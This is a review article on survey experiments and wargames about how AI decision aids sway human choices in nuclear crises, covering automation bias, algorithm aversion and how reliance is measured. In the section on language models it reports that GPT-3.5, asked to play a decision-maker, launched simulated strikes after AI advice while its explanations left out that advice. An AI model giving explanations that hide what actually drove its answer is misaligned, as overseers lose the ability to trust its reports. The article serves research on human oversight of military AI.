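# Survey experiments and wargames on AI decision aids in nuclear crisis choices

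## What an AI decision aid does in a nuclear crisis and how its influence is measured

An AI decision aid gives a human decision-maker a warning, an analysis or a recommendation and leaves the choice to the human. Armed forces are introducing such systems into military command. Researchers study how these systems would affect a leader who has to choose between waiting and launching nuclear weapons, using questionnaires that describe an imaginary crisis and wargames in which people play one out. Some results suggest that AI warnings make a strike more likely, while others suggest that people distrust the machine and hold back. The results may conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Few test a nuclear warning directly, and many use a related task, such as telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

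### The decision

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) reconstructs minute by minute how that decision would run after a Russian missile launch. Within about a minute, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rockets. By minute four, warning teams at NORAD (the US-Canadian aerospace command) and at Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, must rate their confidence in the threat as none, medium or high. A medium or high rating brings the president into an emergency conference by about minute nine. The head of Strategic Command then spends roughly a minute describing the threat and the possible responses, and recommends one. Ground radars confirm the attack between minutes ten and fifteen. The president has until about minute seventeen to decide, and warheads start to land about ten minutes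 later.

That allows seven minutes of deliberation at most. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three.

Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, points out that the president can do nothing until the attack lands, but under pressure might order a strike before the ground radars have reported. A simulated crisis can also offer intermediate steps, such as raising the alert level of the forces.

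The main safeguard against a false alarm is to compare two information sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). A 2011 Strategic Command document on missile warning, which Hayes (2026) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, concedes that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles in a regional war, but warning of an attack on North America has to be unambiguous.

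Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, list software already in use, including algorithms that assess threats in the warning system and programs that lay out options for leaders who are short of time. They expect newer AI to combine data from many sensors to reduce false positives (signs of an attack that is not happening) and confirm real threats sooner. It could also check a missile track against intelligence databases and look for changes in the adversary's behaviour, which comes close to estimating what the enemy intends, and it could recommend a course of action. Much of the system is secret, and they infer part of this account from official statements. The stated US policy is to keep a human "in the loop", and General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

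These outputs differ in whether researchers can check them against a right answer. A warning that missiles are in flight is either true or false. An estimate of the enemy's intentions is also true or false, though perhaps nobody ever learns which. A recommendation to launch or to wait has no agreed answer, since people who accept the same facts can still disagree about what to do. Most of the measures below need a right answer, so they suit warnings much better than recommendations.

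### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a leader launches because of a false warning. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the machine raised no alert, as when duty officers overlook signs of a real attack that the system missed.

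Omission errors are harder to measure than commission errors, because the researcher has to show that people would have noticed the problem without the machine. A medical experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, did this by comparing correct computer support, incorrect support and no support. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than with no system.

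Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is correct or more reliable than the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

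Ideally, people's judgments are calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Likewise, if an aid attaches 90% confidence to its warnings, about nine in ten of them should be true. A leader can be well calibrated about a mediocre aid by giving it only modest weight.

### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Every piece of advice that has a right answer falls into one of four cells. The letters stand for the number of cases in each.

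| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | *a*: correct use. Rate: *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) | *b*: under-reliance, a sign of algorithm aversion. Rate: *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) |
| **Advice is wrong** | *c*: over-reliance, or automation bias by commission. Rate: *c* ÷ (*c* + *d*) | *d*: correct rejection. Rate: *d* ÷ (*c* + *d*) |

The denominator for each rate is the total for its row, not the total number of cases, and this choice can reverse a conclusion. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials, overrode wrong advice in 9.7%, and followed wrong advice in the remaining 15.3%. They look too distrustful by these figures, because they rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. But when each figure is divided by its row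 total, they look too trusting, because they rejected about 28% of the right advice and followed about 61% of the wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young civilians with some university education identify aircraft with advice from what they described as an AI or a human analyst. Their summary reports automation bias in 9.0% of trials for the civilians and 3.9% for the cadets, but those percentages include trials where the advice was right and automation bias could not occur. Their regression, restricted to wrong advice, gives adjusted rates of 18.2% and 8.3%, which are about twice as high but still show more automation bias among the civilians.

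Their figure for algorithm aversion, about 45% in both groups, is less reliable. The number of trials they divide by is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it may include trials in which the person's first answer already matched the correct advice and there was nothing to reject.

A percentage of all trials changes with the mix of right and wrong advice, even if people behave in exactly the same way. Row rates avoid this problem, which matters in nuclear warning because no laboratory uses the real mix. No state has yet fired nuclear missiles at the United States, so every alarm of such an attack has been false. Row rates can still change if the aid's record affects how people behave. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied.

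### Measuring influence

Following advice does not prove that the advice had an effect, because the person may have intended to do the same thing anyway. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, report a workshop that simulated a nuclear crisis, in which participants embraced AI output that reinforced their views and dismissed output that contradicted them. Counting only how often such people agreed with the AI would make them appear to rely on it heavily.

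Researchers often ask participants for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and ask again. For a yes-or-no choice, they can then compute the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of times people changed their answer to match the system, divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. The same paper also measures how often people switched when they were wrong and the advice was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise looks only at cases of initial disagreement, and reports over-reliance as a share of the AI's wrong answers and under-reliance as a share of its right ones.

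For numerical answers the usual measure is weight on advice. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, write it as:

**Weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|**

Suppose an adviser puts the chance that an attack is real at 20%, the AI's estimate is 80%, and the adviser then moves to 50%. The adviser has moved 30 points out of a possible 60, so the weight on advice is 0.5, the same as averaging the two estimates. A weight of 0 means the adviser ignored the advice, and 1 means the adviser adopted it completely. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so researchers drop the case. Because the formula uses absolute distances, it also gives the same weight to a move towards the advice and an equal move away from it. Weight on advice suits estimates of how likely an attack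 is to be real better than it suits the launch decision itself, because that decision is either yes or no.

Neither measure shows whether the influence was deserved, because neither tests whether people can tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that users who accept everything a very accurate system suggests will score well, even though they are merely complying. Between two of the conditions in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the share of right advice that participants followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice that they caught fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. This suggests that participants became more willing to follow the AI without getting better at judging its advice. Some researchers don't measure this judgment and ask only whether the human and the AI together do better than the human alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance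 to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this approach outcome-oriented.

### How the evidence comes about

Nuclear weapons have been used in war only against Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, before there were missile warnings to interpret. Researchers have no record of launch decisions with and without AI to compare, so they have to generate their own data.

In a survey experiment, each respondent reads a randomly assigned version of a scenario. One group might read that an AI system detected the launch (the treatment) and another that human analysts did (the control). Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, so a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the wording. Surveys are cheap enough to reach thousands of people, but they give each person only a limited experience of a crisis, often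 a few paragraphs and a question answered alone.

A conjoint experiment is a survey experiment that randomly varies many features at once. Respondents might compare two decision aids that differ in accuracy, speed, who checks the output and whether they recommend force. With enough comparisons, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support, averaged over the others. Paul Lushenko published a conjoint experiment in 2025 on trust in AI within the US military. The method is useful for ranking features by their effect on support, but it records which aid people say they would prefer and doesn't show what they do when an aid disagrees with them.

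*Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) proposes defining a wargame by four elements, which are human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and consequences for the players' choices. Unlike people answering a questionnaire, players argue, misread each other and face the consequences of their last move. Researchers can run a wargame as an experiment by playing it many times and changing one element between treatment and control games.

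Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, ran one series on cyber operations and nuclear command over three years with 580 players. They played in about 115 teams, and because teammates decide together, the effective sample size is closer to 115 than to 580. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, warns that the staff who decide the outcome of each move work quickly and out of sight, and sometimes steer a game in the direction they want. She advises against using wargames for any question that real-world data can answer. Real-world data can't answer questions about nuclear launch, but how far players' behaviour carries over to real stakes is still disputed.

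### What each comparison can prove

Whatever the method, a result depends on what the researcher compares with what.

Comparing AI advice with no advice measures the whole effect of adding the aid, but it cannot separate the effect of what the advice says from the effect of its coming from an AI. If people who receive an AI warning of attack choose to strike more often than people who receive no warning, they may be responding to the warning itself, and the same warning from a colonel might have had the same effect. No advice is also an odd baseline for a president who, on Blair's timeline, already gets a recommendation from a human commander.

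Researchers can isolate the effect of attributing advice to an algorithm by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label. Bogert and colleagues asked people to estimate the size of crowds in photographs and gave them the correct number, attributed either to an algorithm or to the average guess of 5,000 people. In their first experiment, with 530 participants, the algorithm label raised the weight on advice by about 0.11. Because only the label differed, it must have caused the increase. But this kind of comparison doesn't show whether adding either adviser makes a crisis more dangerous, or whether the extra trust was wise.

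A test for automation bias has to include some wrong advice. When Bogert and colleagues gave advice that was double the correct number on half of the questions, people gave the bad advice less weight, and discounted it slightly more when it came from an algorithm than from a crowd. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some degree. The test is fair only if respondents have some way to check the advice. For this reason, Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias only in their easier rounds, where the aircraft's features were visible. In the hardest rounds, a feature needed for the answer was completely hidden. Many crisis scenarios resemble the hardest rounds, because a respondent who reads that an AI system has detected a launch cannot inspect the satellite data. Believing a warning that later turns out to be false may then be reasonable trust in a source with a good record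 rather than automation bias.

Kahn and colleagues combined several of these comparisons in one study. They varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human, whether it was correct, and how much testing the adviser had undergone, and they added a condition without advice, for a total of nine conditions. Respondents who got no advice had no chance to revise their answers. The study can therefore be used to compare AI with human advice and correct with incorrect advice, but not to measure how often people change their minds unprompted.

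## The view that AI warnings push people towards a strike

Several researchers and advocacy groups fear that people who have learned to trust an AI decision aid would go along with a false warning and start a nuclear war that neither side intended. They doubt that governments that promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons can count on that human to overrule the AI when it is wrong. Their evidence comes mostly from accidents and from research in other fields. The most direct test so far is an undergraduate thesis with 113 participants.

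### Why a human in charge may not be enough

Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, accepts that AI could make a crisis safer because it can assess intelligence far faster than an analyst and without fear or anger. Rautenbach's concern is that a system could be wrong but look right. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and developers would have to train a warning system largely on simulations because real data on nuclear attacks barely exist. Such systems can also assign high confidence to wrong answers. Rautenbach's longer report of the same year gives the example of a dog-recognition program that labels a cat a corgi with 99% confidence. An officer with only a few minutes could not work out how the system had reached its conclusion.

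The longer report also considers why past false alarms did not lead to a strike. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles at its highest level of confidence. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought the attack far too small to be real and reported a false alarm. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made the US system show 2,200 Soviet missiles, and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to tell President Carter when a final call corrected the mistake. Rautenbach argues that distrust of computers helped to prevent disaster in such cases, and that a more capable machine would weaken that distrust. The president might still give the order, but in practice the decision would have passed to the machine, which Rautenbach calls "pre-delegation".

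This argument can hold even if AI makes fewer mistakes than today's systems. The risk of a launch on a false alarm is roughly the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that people act on one. A better aid produces fewer false alarms, but if people trust it more, the chance that they act on one may rise by a larger factor than the number of false alarms falls.

Others make much the same case. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written by Christian Ruhl to advise philanthropists, lists automation bias among the ways military AI could make nuclear war more likely. The Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), a literature review, warns that an arms race could lead states to deploy systems too early and "develop a culture of automation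 bias". It says human control of the launch decision is absolutely necessary but not sufficient.

Chaudhry and Klein (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, make the strongest version of this claim. They write that if an AI system reported that an adversary had launched, humans would be unlikely to oppose the conclusion, "regardless of its validity". They attribute this to "studies", but the source they cite is a BBC News article about why people trust machines too much, which is weak support for a prediction about nuclear officers.

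The most cited accidents in this debate happened in the 2003 Iraq War, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. In one case, by Rautenbach's account, the system mistook a fighter for a missile. In the other, it tracked a missile that did not exist, and the interceptor locked on to a friendly aircraft nearby. US Army investigators found that automation bias was a factor, according to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute. So trained crews do sometimes act on a machine's mistake, with lethal results. But firing at what looks like an incoming missile is a much smaller step than starting a nuclear war, and a president might demand much better evidence.

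At the European Leadership Network workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe, some participants worried that leaders would treat an AI's "likelihood estimates" as objective truth. Participants also thought that leaders fear missing a real attack more than overreacting to a false one, which would make an alarming estimate especially persuasive. Pogrebna and Paul present these as reflections and measure no effect on decisions. They call AI a "bias modulator" that can entrench a group's assumptions or expose them, and they do not claim that it always pushes people towards a strike.

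The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warns that opaque AI recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting, even when the AI is not part of the nuclear weapon systems. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that decision aids may create "illusions of certainty" and so favour aggression. The argument is theoretical, and the paper supports it with a comparison to the reported use of AI for choosing targets in Gaza and Ukraine.

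### Would anyone strike on a prediction alone?

An AI aid might warn of an attack before any missile is launched. The Soviet Union tried a crude version of this in the early 1980s. About 300 operatives tracked 292 indicators, including the location of nuclear warheads, and a primitive computer used their reports to help assess whether to strike first.

Participants at SIPRI workshops in 2020 found it hard to believe that a state would launch a pre-emptive strike on an algorithm's output alone. They expected leaders to wait for tangible evidence, such as a detection by the early-warning system. Rautenbach is less sure, because people may lose patience in a crisis, they may come to trust the machine almost automatically, and waiting for the missiles to appear would defeat the purpose of predicting them.

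In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao Burga reports an experiment run for an undergraduate thesis at Brown University. The 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with less than two minutes for each. In every crisis they saw 25 early-warning indicators. Some were reassuring, such as a report of no abnormalities, and others were alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications that might mean a switch to secure channels before an attack. Participants then estimated the chance of a North Korean launch, from 0 to 100%, and chose whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

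Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment. Burga told them that it came from a large language model (LLM) trained further on military and nuclear security data, but had written or adjusted the assessments to suit the experiment. Participants could see every indicator the assessment was supposedly based on, so they could check the AI's conclusion against the evidence.

The first four crises, in random order, were practice. After each one, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge their own accuracy and the AI's. The AI was roughly right all four times for one group, but for another it failed once, giving an absurdly high risk for a crisis that looked calm. In the fifth crisis the indicators again looked fairly calm, but the AI's report to both groups that had an AI put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended striking first.

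| Group | AI's record in practice | Advice in the last crisis | Launched a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | None | 3 of 34 (8.8%) |
| Reliable AI | Right four times out of four | 67% risk, strike first | 11 of 35 (31.4%) |
| AI with an early failure | Right three times out of four | 67% risk, strike first | 4 of 44 (9.1%) |

Burga's summary gives the percentages but not the group sizes. These counts are the only ones that fit both the percentages and the total of 113, and they also reproduce Burga's p-value of 0.967 for the difference between no AI and the AI that had failed.

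More than three times as many people launched with the reliable AI as with none, which Burga calls automation bias. Whether following the AI was a mistake is less clear, since a 67% estimate can be reasonable even if no attack comes. But the result suggests the SIPRI participants were too confident, because nearly a third of the group chose nuclear war based on a prediction that the visible evidence did not support. It also contradicts Chaudhry and Klein. Even after a perfect run of practice rounds, 24 of the 35 people rejected the AI's advice.

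### How precise the result is

Eleven people with the reliable AI launched. About three would have if they had launched at the same rate as people with no AI, so the finding depends on roughly eight people.

The gap between the two groups is 31.4% − 8.8%, or 22.6 percentage points. The usual formula for its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one sample to another, is:

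**Standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂]**

Here *p* is the share of each group that launched and *n* is the size of the group. With 11 of 35 and 3 of 34 launching, the standard error is about 9.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from roughly 5 to 41 points. The formula is crude when counts are this small, but Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives a similar range of about 3 to 40 points.

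The experiment is therefore good evidence that the effect exists in this setting, but poor evidence of its size. "More than threefold" is accurate for the sample, where the ratio is 3.6, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 12. That range includes effects too small to matter much and effects large enough to make the AI extremely dangerous in a command post.

A standard chi-square test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, so a gap this large would appear about one time in fifty if the AI had no effect. That is below the conventional limit of 0.05, but the p-value would have risen to 0.06 if two of the eleven people who launched had held back. The original p-value is also slightly above the stricter limit of 0.0166 that Burga used to account for multiple comparisons when comparing people with language models.

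The evidence for a difference between the two AI groups is slightly stronger. The gap is 22.3 points, with an interval of about 5 to 40 and a p-value of 0.01. This comparison is also more informative in some ways, because both groups read the same assessment and advice in the last crisis and differed only in their earlier experience with the AI.

That comparison puts rough numbers on Rautenbach's argument. People acted on the false warning 31.4% of the time when the AI had always been right, and 9.1% when they had seen it fail. If real decision-makers differed by as much, a fully trusted aid would have to produce about 71% fewer false alarms than a distrusted one to keep the risk the same. The estimates are far too imprecise to apply to a real warning system, but they show why a more accurate aid isn't automatically safer.

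### The launch threshold

Burga also looked at how high people's own estimates of the risk of attack had to be before they launched. A logistic regression modelled the probability of choosing to launch at each level of estimated risk. For the human participants, a launch became more likely than not at an estimated risk of about 61%.

Perceived risk strongly predicted the decision. If one decision to launch and one decision to hold back were picked at random, the launch would have the higher risk estimate more than 94% of the time. This suggests that the AI may have influenced people by raising their estimate of the danger, and that those whose estimate rose far enough launched. In support of this, people with the reliable AI gave significantly higher risk estimates than people with no AI, even though the indicators were the same.

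The AI's figure of 67% is just above the 61% threshold, so participants who adopted it completely would usually launch, but those who only took it into account might not. A participant who put the risk at 20% based on the indicators would have to move 41 of the 47 points towards the AI's figure to reach the threshold, a weight on advice of 0.87. One who started at 40% would need a weight of 0.78. A weight of 0.5 would leave both well below the threshold.

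The launch rate may therefore depend heavily on the percentage Burga chose for the warning. The participant who started at 20% would need a weight of only 0.59 to reach the threshold if the warning were 90%. If the warning were 60%, that person would stay below the threshold even with complete trust in it, unless the advice to strike had its own effect. Burga tested only a 67% warning, so these are predictions from the curve.

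There are two reasons to be careful with the threshold. Participants gave a risk estimate and a decision for the same crisis, so some may have decided to launch and then chosen a number to justify it. The AI also gave its estimate together with a recommendation, which could have persuaded some people directly by making a strike seem more acceptable at a given level of risk. To separate the effects of the estimate and the recommendation, an experimenter would have to give some participants only the 67% estimate.

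### Trust in a machine, or trust in any adviser

No group in Burga's experiment received human advice. Burga acknowledges that participants might have followed a credible human analyst just as willingly, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong name. Kahn and colleagues included human advisers but did not study a nuclear crisis.

The results from the group that saw the AI fail partly address this problem. Its members read the same 67% figure and the same advice to strike, yet they launched about as often as people with no AI. The warning's wording alone therefore changed few decisions, and people followed the warning mainly when its source had a good record. A human analyst who had been right four times out of four might have been equally persuasive. If so, the danger of a strike would be just as real, but it would come from trusted advice in general.

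The findings also rest on a single test crisis, in which the opponent was North Korea. People might be slower to launch in a crisis with Russia, because a pre-emptive strike may look more likely to succeed against a small arsenal than against Russia's. The test crisis involved no missiles in flight. Burga compares the participants' position to Petrov's, but Petrov had a report of an attack under way, whereas they had a forecast. The result is better evidence about striking first on a prediction than about the few minutes a president would have after satellites detected a launch.

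Participants could also only launch or not launch. In a real crisis they could have raised the nuclear alert level, which the other side might see as a threat and respond to by raising its own. Burga describes such a spiral as one of the main dangers of over-reliance, but the experiment could not detect it. Some participants who chose not to launch might have taken a smaller but still dangerous step, and some who launched might have preferred to wait on higher alert.

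Of the participants, 68% said they had no significant relevant expertise. About 14% knew about AI, 9% about international relations or security, and 7% about nuclear security. That 7% is roughly eight people spread over three groups, far too few to show whether specialists behaved differently. Burga lists reasons why real leaders might rely on an AI more or less than these participants did.

Burga hoped to continue the work and perhaps publish it, and offered the materials to anyone who wanted to build on them. No journal article or replication appears to have followed, although a finding that depends on about eight decisions badly needs replicating.

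### The language models

Burga also gave the survey to OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the last crisis. With the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. GPT-3.5's launch threshold was about 54%, lower than people's. In five of its nine launches, its explanation left out the AI's warning and described the indicators themselves as alarming, so its stated reasons did not reliably show what had changed its answer.

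These runs are now mainly of historical interest. Both models are several generations old, and ten runs of one model are not like ten different people. More recent work has put newer models in charge of simulated nuclear crises. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for example, used versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. But as Computer Weekly pointed out, that study did not examine how humans respond to an AI's advice, so it does not help answer Burga's main question.

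### Early failure as a form of training

The most hopeful result is that one bad mistake during practice seemed to remove the effect of the AI's advice. Burga therefore suggests training operators in simulated crises where the decision aid fails in different ways, so that they learn its weaknesses before they have to depend on it. Rautenbach also recommends training and "a healthy degree of skepticism", along with policies that give leaders more time to decide.

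Burga calls the evidence for this tentative, and the estimate is imprecise. The launch rate after an early failure was almost the same as with no AI, but the 95% interval for the difference extends about 13 points in either direction. More than half of the original 23-point effect could have remained without the experiment detecting it. Participants had also seen the failure at most four rounds earlier, in the same session, while an officer might have to remember the lesson for years.

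The practice failure also closely resembled the final test. Both times, the AI reported a high risk while the indicators looked calm. People who had just seen this mistake may have recognised it when it happened again. They might not have noticed a different one, such as an AI reporting a low risk while an attack is being prepared.

It is also unclear what the participants learned. Burga thinks they returned to their own reasoning and examined the AI's output more critically. But the launch rate would have been the same if they had simply ignored the AI. Their risk estimates fit either explanation, since the AI's warning did not shift them significantly. An aid that is right three times out of four deserves some weight, and ignoring it entirely would be algorithm aversion. Burga could have tested for this by adding another crisis in which the AI gave a correct warning. If participants who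 had seen it fail dismissed that warning too, the training would have replaced overreliance with algorithm aversion.

Real warning crews cannot easily get this kind of experience on the job. Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. Yet Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warned that leaders could be lulled into trusting a system when they had little data on how well it predicts an attack. Both could be right, depending on what the experience contains. An aid that correctly reports "no attack" every day for ten years builds an impressive record without being tested in a serious crisis.

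Burga's practice rounds had a milder version of the same problem. An aid that is right only 80% of the time has a 41% chance of getting all four rounds correct. Participants with the reliable AI could not tell from those rounds whether it was perfect or right only 80% of the time, and nearly a third of them launched a nuclear strike on its advice.

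## The view that people distrust AI and act more cautiously

In Burga's experiment, participants who had seen the AI fail launched about as often as those with no AI. Some researchers think experienced decision-makers start with similar doubts, so AI advice would make them slower to use force. Their main support comes from survey experiments on American national security experts and on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Both groups are much closer to military decisions than Burga's participants were, but these experiments did not ask them to respond to a nuclear warning.

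### The case for restraint

Leaders usually want to be fairly sure of the facts before ordering an attack. If a report from an AI leaves them less sure than the same report from human analysts would, they will order fewer attacks. The argument holds even if the AI is inaccurate, because a false alarm does little harm if nobody believes it.

On this view, distrust of AI should grow with the stakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reviews earlier research and links algorithm aversion to ethical concern about automated advice in high-risk decisions. It also notes that people often find an algorithm's decisions hard to understand, even when they lead to better outcomes. Both problems would be severe in a nuclear crisis.

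Fear of blame could add to the caution. Lushenko (2026) suggests in *AI, trust, and the war room* that leaders who adopted a machine's recommendations and then lost a war could face anything from censure to removal from office. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equally bad. Waiting would then be the safer choice for someone who doubts the AI. But participants in the workshop Pogrebna and Paul describe thought nuclear leaders fear missing a real attack more than overreacting to a false one, which would weaken or reverse this effect.

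In October 2023 Lushenko used a conjoint experiment to survey officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts the claim that servicemembers defer to machines uncritically. A nuclear warning aid would probably do badly on at least two of these features, because it would inform decisions about using nuclear weapons and no state is likely to let foreigners inspect it. However, the experiment measured only the trust that officers reported.

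### Experts and AI intelligence

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022), which reports two survey experiments on US national security experts. One described a crisis between states and varied whether AI or humans had analysed the intelligence for the experts' own side. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had done the analysis.

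This result and Burga's can both be true, because the two experiments make different comparisons. Burga compared an AI's warning with no warning, whereas Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg compared AI analysis with human analysis. In Burga's experiment, about 9% of people would strike with no warning and about 31% after a warning from an AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 45% would strike after the same warning from human analysts. The AI's warning would then more than triple the number of strikes compared with no warning, but still lead to fewer strikes than the human analysts' warning.

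The relevant comparison depends on how a government uses the AI. If the AI takes over work that human warning teams already do, the experts' reaction suggests that leaders would become more cautious. If it predicts attacks that no human team would have predicted, Burga's comparison fits better, and the AI could add to the danger even though leaders trust it less than they trust people.

The paper appeared in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the experts' doubts may have come partly from unfamiliarity with AI. Christopher Whyte, who studies crisis decisions at Virginia Commonwealth University, is sceptical that exposure alone would remove such hesitation. According to the VCU Wilder School, he ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, comparing crises with no AI, with AI as a decision aid and with AI that had authority to make decisions. When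 the AI was in charge, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. He attributes this to simultaneous uncertainty about what the technology can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible.

But when the AI was only an aid, participants behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis. This counts against the view that AI advice restrains the use of force, because stated US policy is to keep a human in the loop, so a president would use AI as an aid. Perhaps Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts were more cautious because AI seemed to have taken over the analysis, whereas Whyte's participants saw it as one tool among others.

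### Why the same distrust can lead to retaliation

In the scenario for Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's other experiment, an accident involving a rival's weapon had killed American troops. The experts judged the accident more deserving of retaliation if the weapon was AI-enabled than if only humans operated it. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that national security practitioners are less forgiving of AI systems that go wrong than of humans who make similar mistakes.

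Experts may distrust AI equally in both experiments, but the distrust affects a different judgement in each. An expert reading an intelligence report has to decide whether it is true, and doubts about the AI weaken the case for attacking. After the accident, experts know the troops are dead and have to decide how much to blame the rival. A human operator's mistake can be put down to panic or bad luck, but a mistake by an AI draws attention to the government's decision to deploy it. The less reliable experts think AI is, the more reckless that decision looks. They might also have reasoned that the accident could happen again because every copy of the weapon has the same fault, which would be a reason to respond even without anger.

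In a talk on the same experiments, the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, Lin-Greenberg stresses that AI can change how decision-makers perceive a rival. Those perceptions do not always make them more aggressive. In another of Whyte's studies, which the VCU Wilder School also describes, emergency and national security professionals were more hesitant and doubted their own abilities more when a simulated attack was entirely AI-driven than when human hackers carried it out. These professionals faced an attack in progress and did not know its limits, while Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts were judging an accident that was over. The experts were also rating how much retaliation the accident deserved, and someone can think retaliation is deserved but still advise against it.

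In the same crisis, both reactions could push leaders towards retaliation. For example, a rival's AI-enabled weapon might sink an American ship, and an American AI system might study the rival's communications and correctly conclude that the sinking was an accident. Leaders who distrust AI might give that conclusion too little weight and also blame the rival more because its weapon used AI. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg tested the reactions separately, so their combined effect is unknown.

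### The Israeli targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, is a more realistic test of a decision aid. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting, then tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total. In the basic task, as described on the project's University of Haifa web page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence about a target that comes from either AI or human analysts. The researchers did not know in advance which source participants would favour. AI might seem more objective, but its limits and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its errors might put people off.

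*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than AI. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. According to Shereshevsky, the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but this is a single study with clear limitations.

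The experiments also tested whether explanations would help. According to Shereshevsky, giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human sources. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, makes a weaker claim, describing reduced algorithm aversion and more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. The weaker claim is safer because a gap may still exist even if it is too small for an experiment to detect.

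A reader discussing the paper's figures under Schneier's post says the scenarios in the second experiment came with three pieces of source data. If that is right, participants saw some of the evidence behind the recommendation. This kind of "explainable AI" is more useful to an officer than a description of how the software works. Explanations may not persuade everyone, though. Hood (2023), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, found that experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI gave more explainable recommendations, but that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

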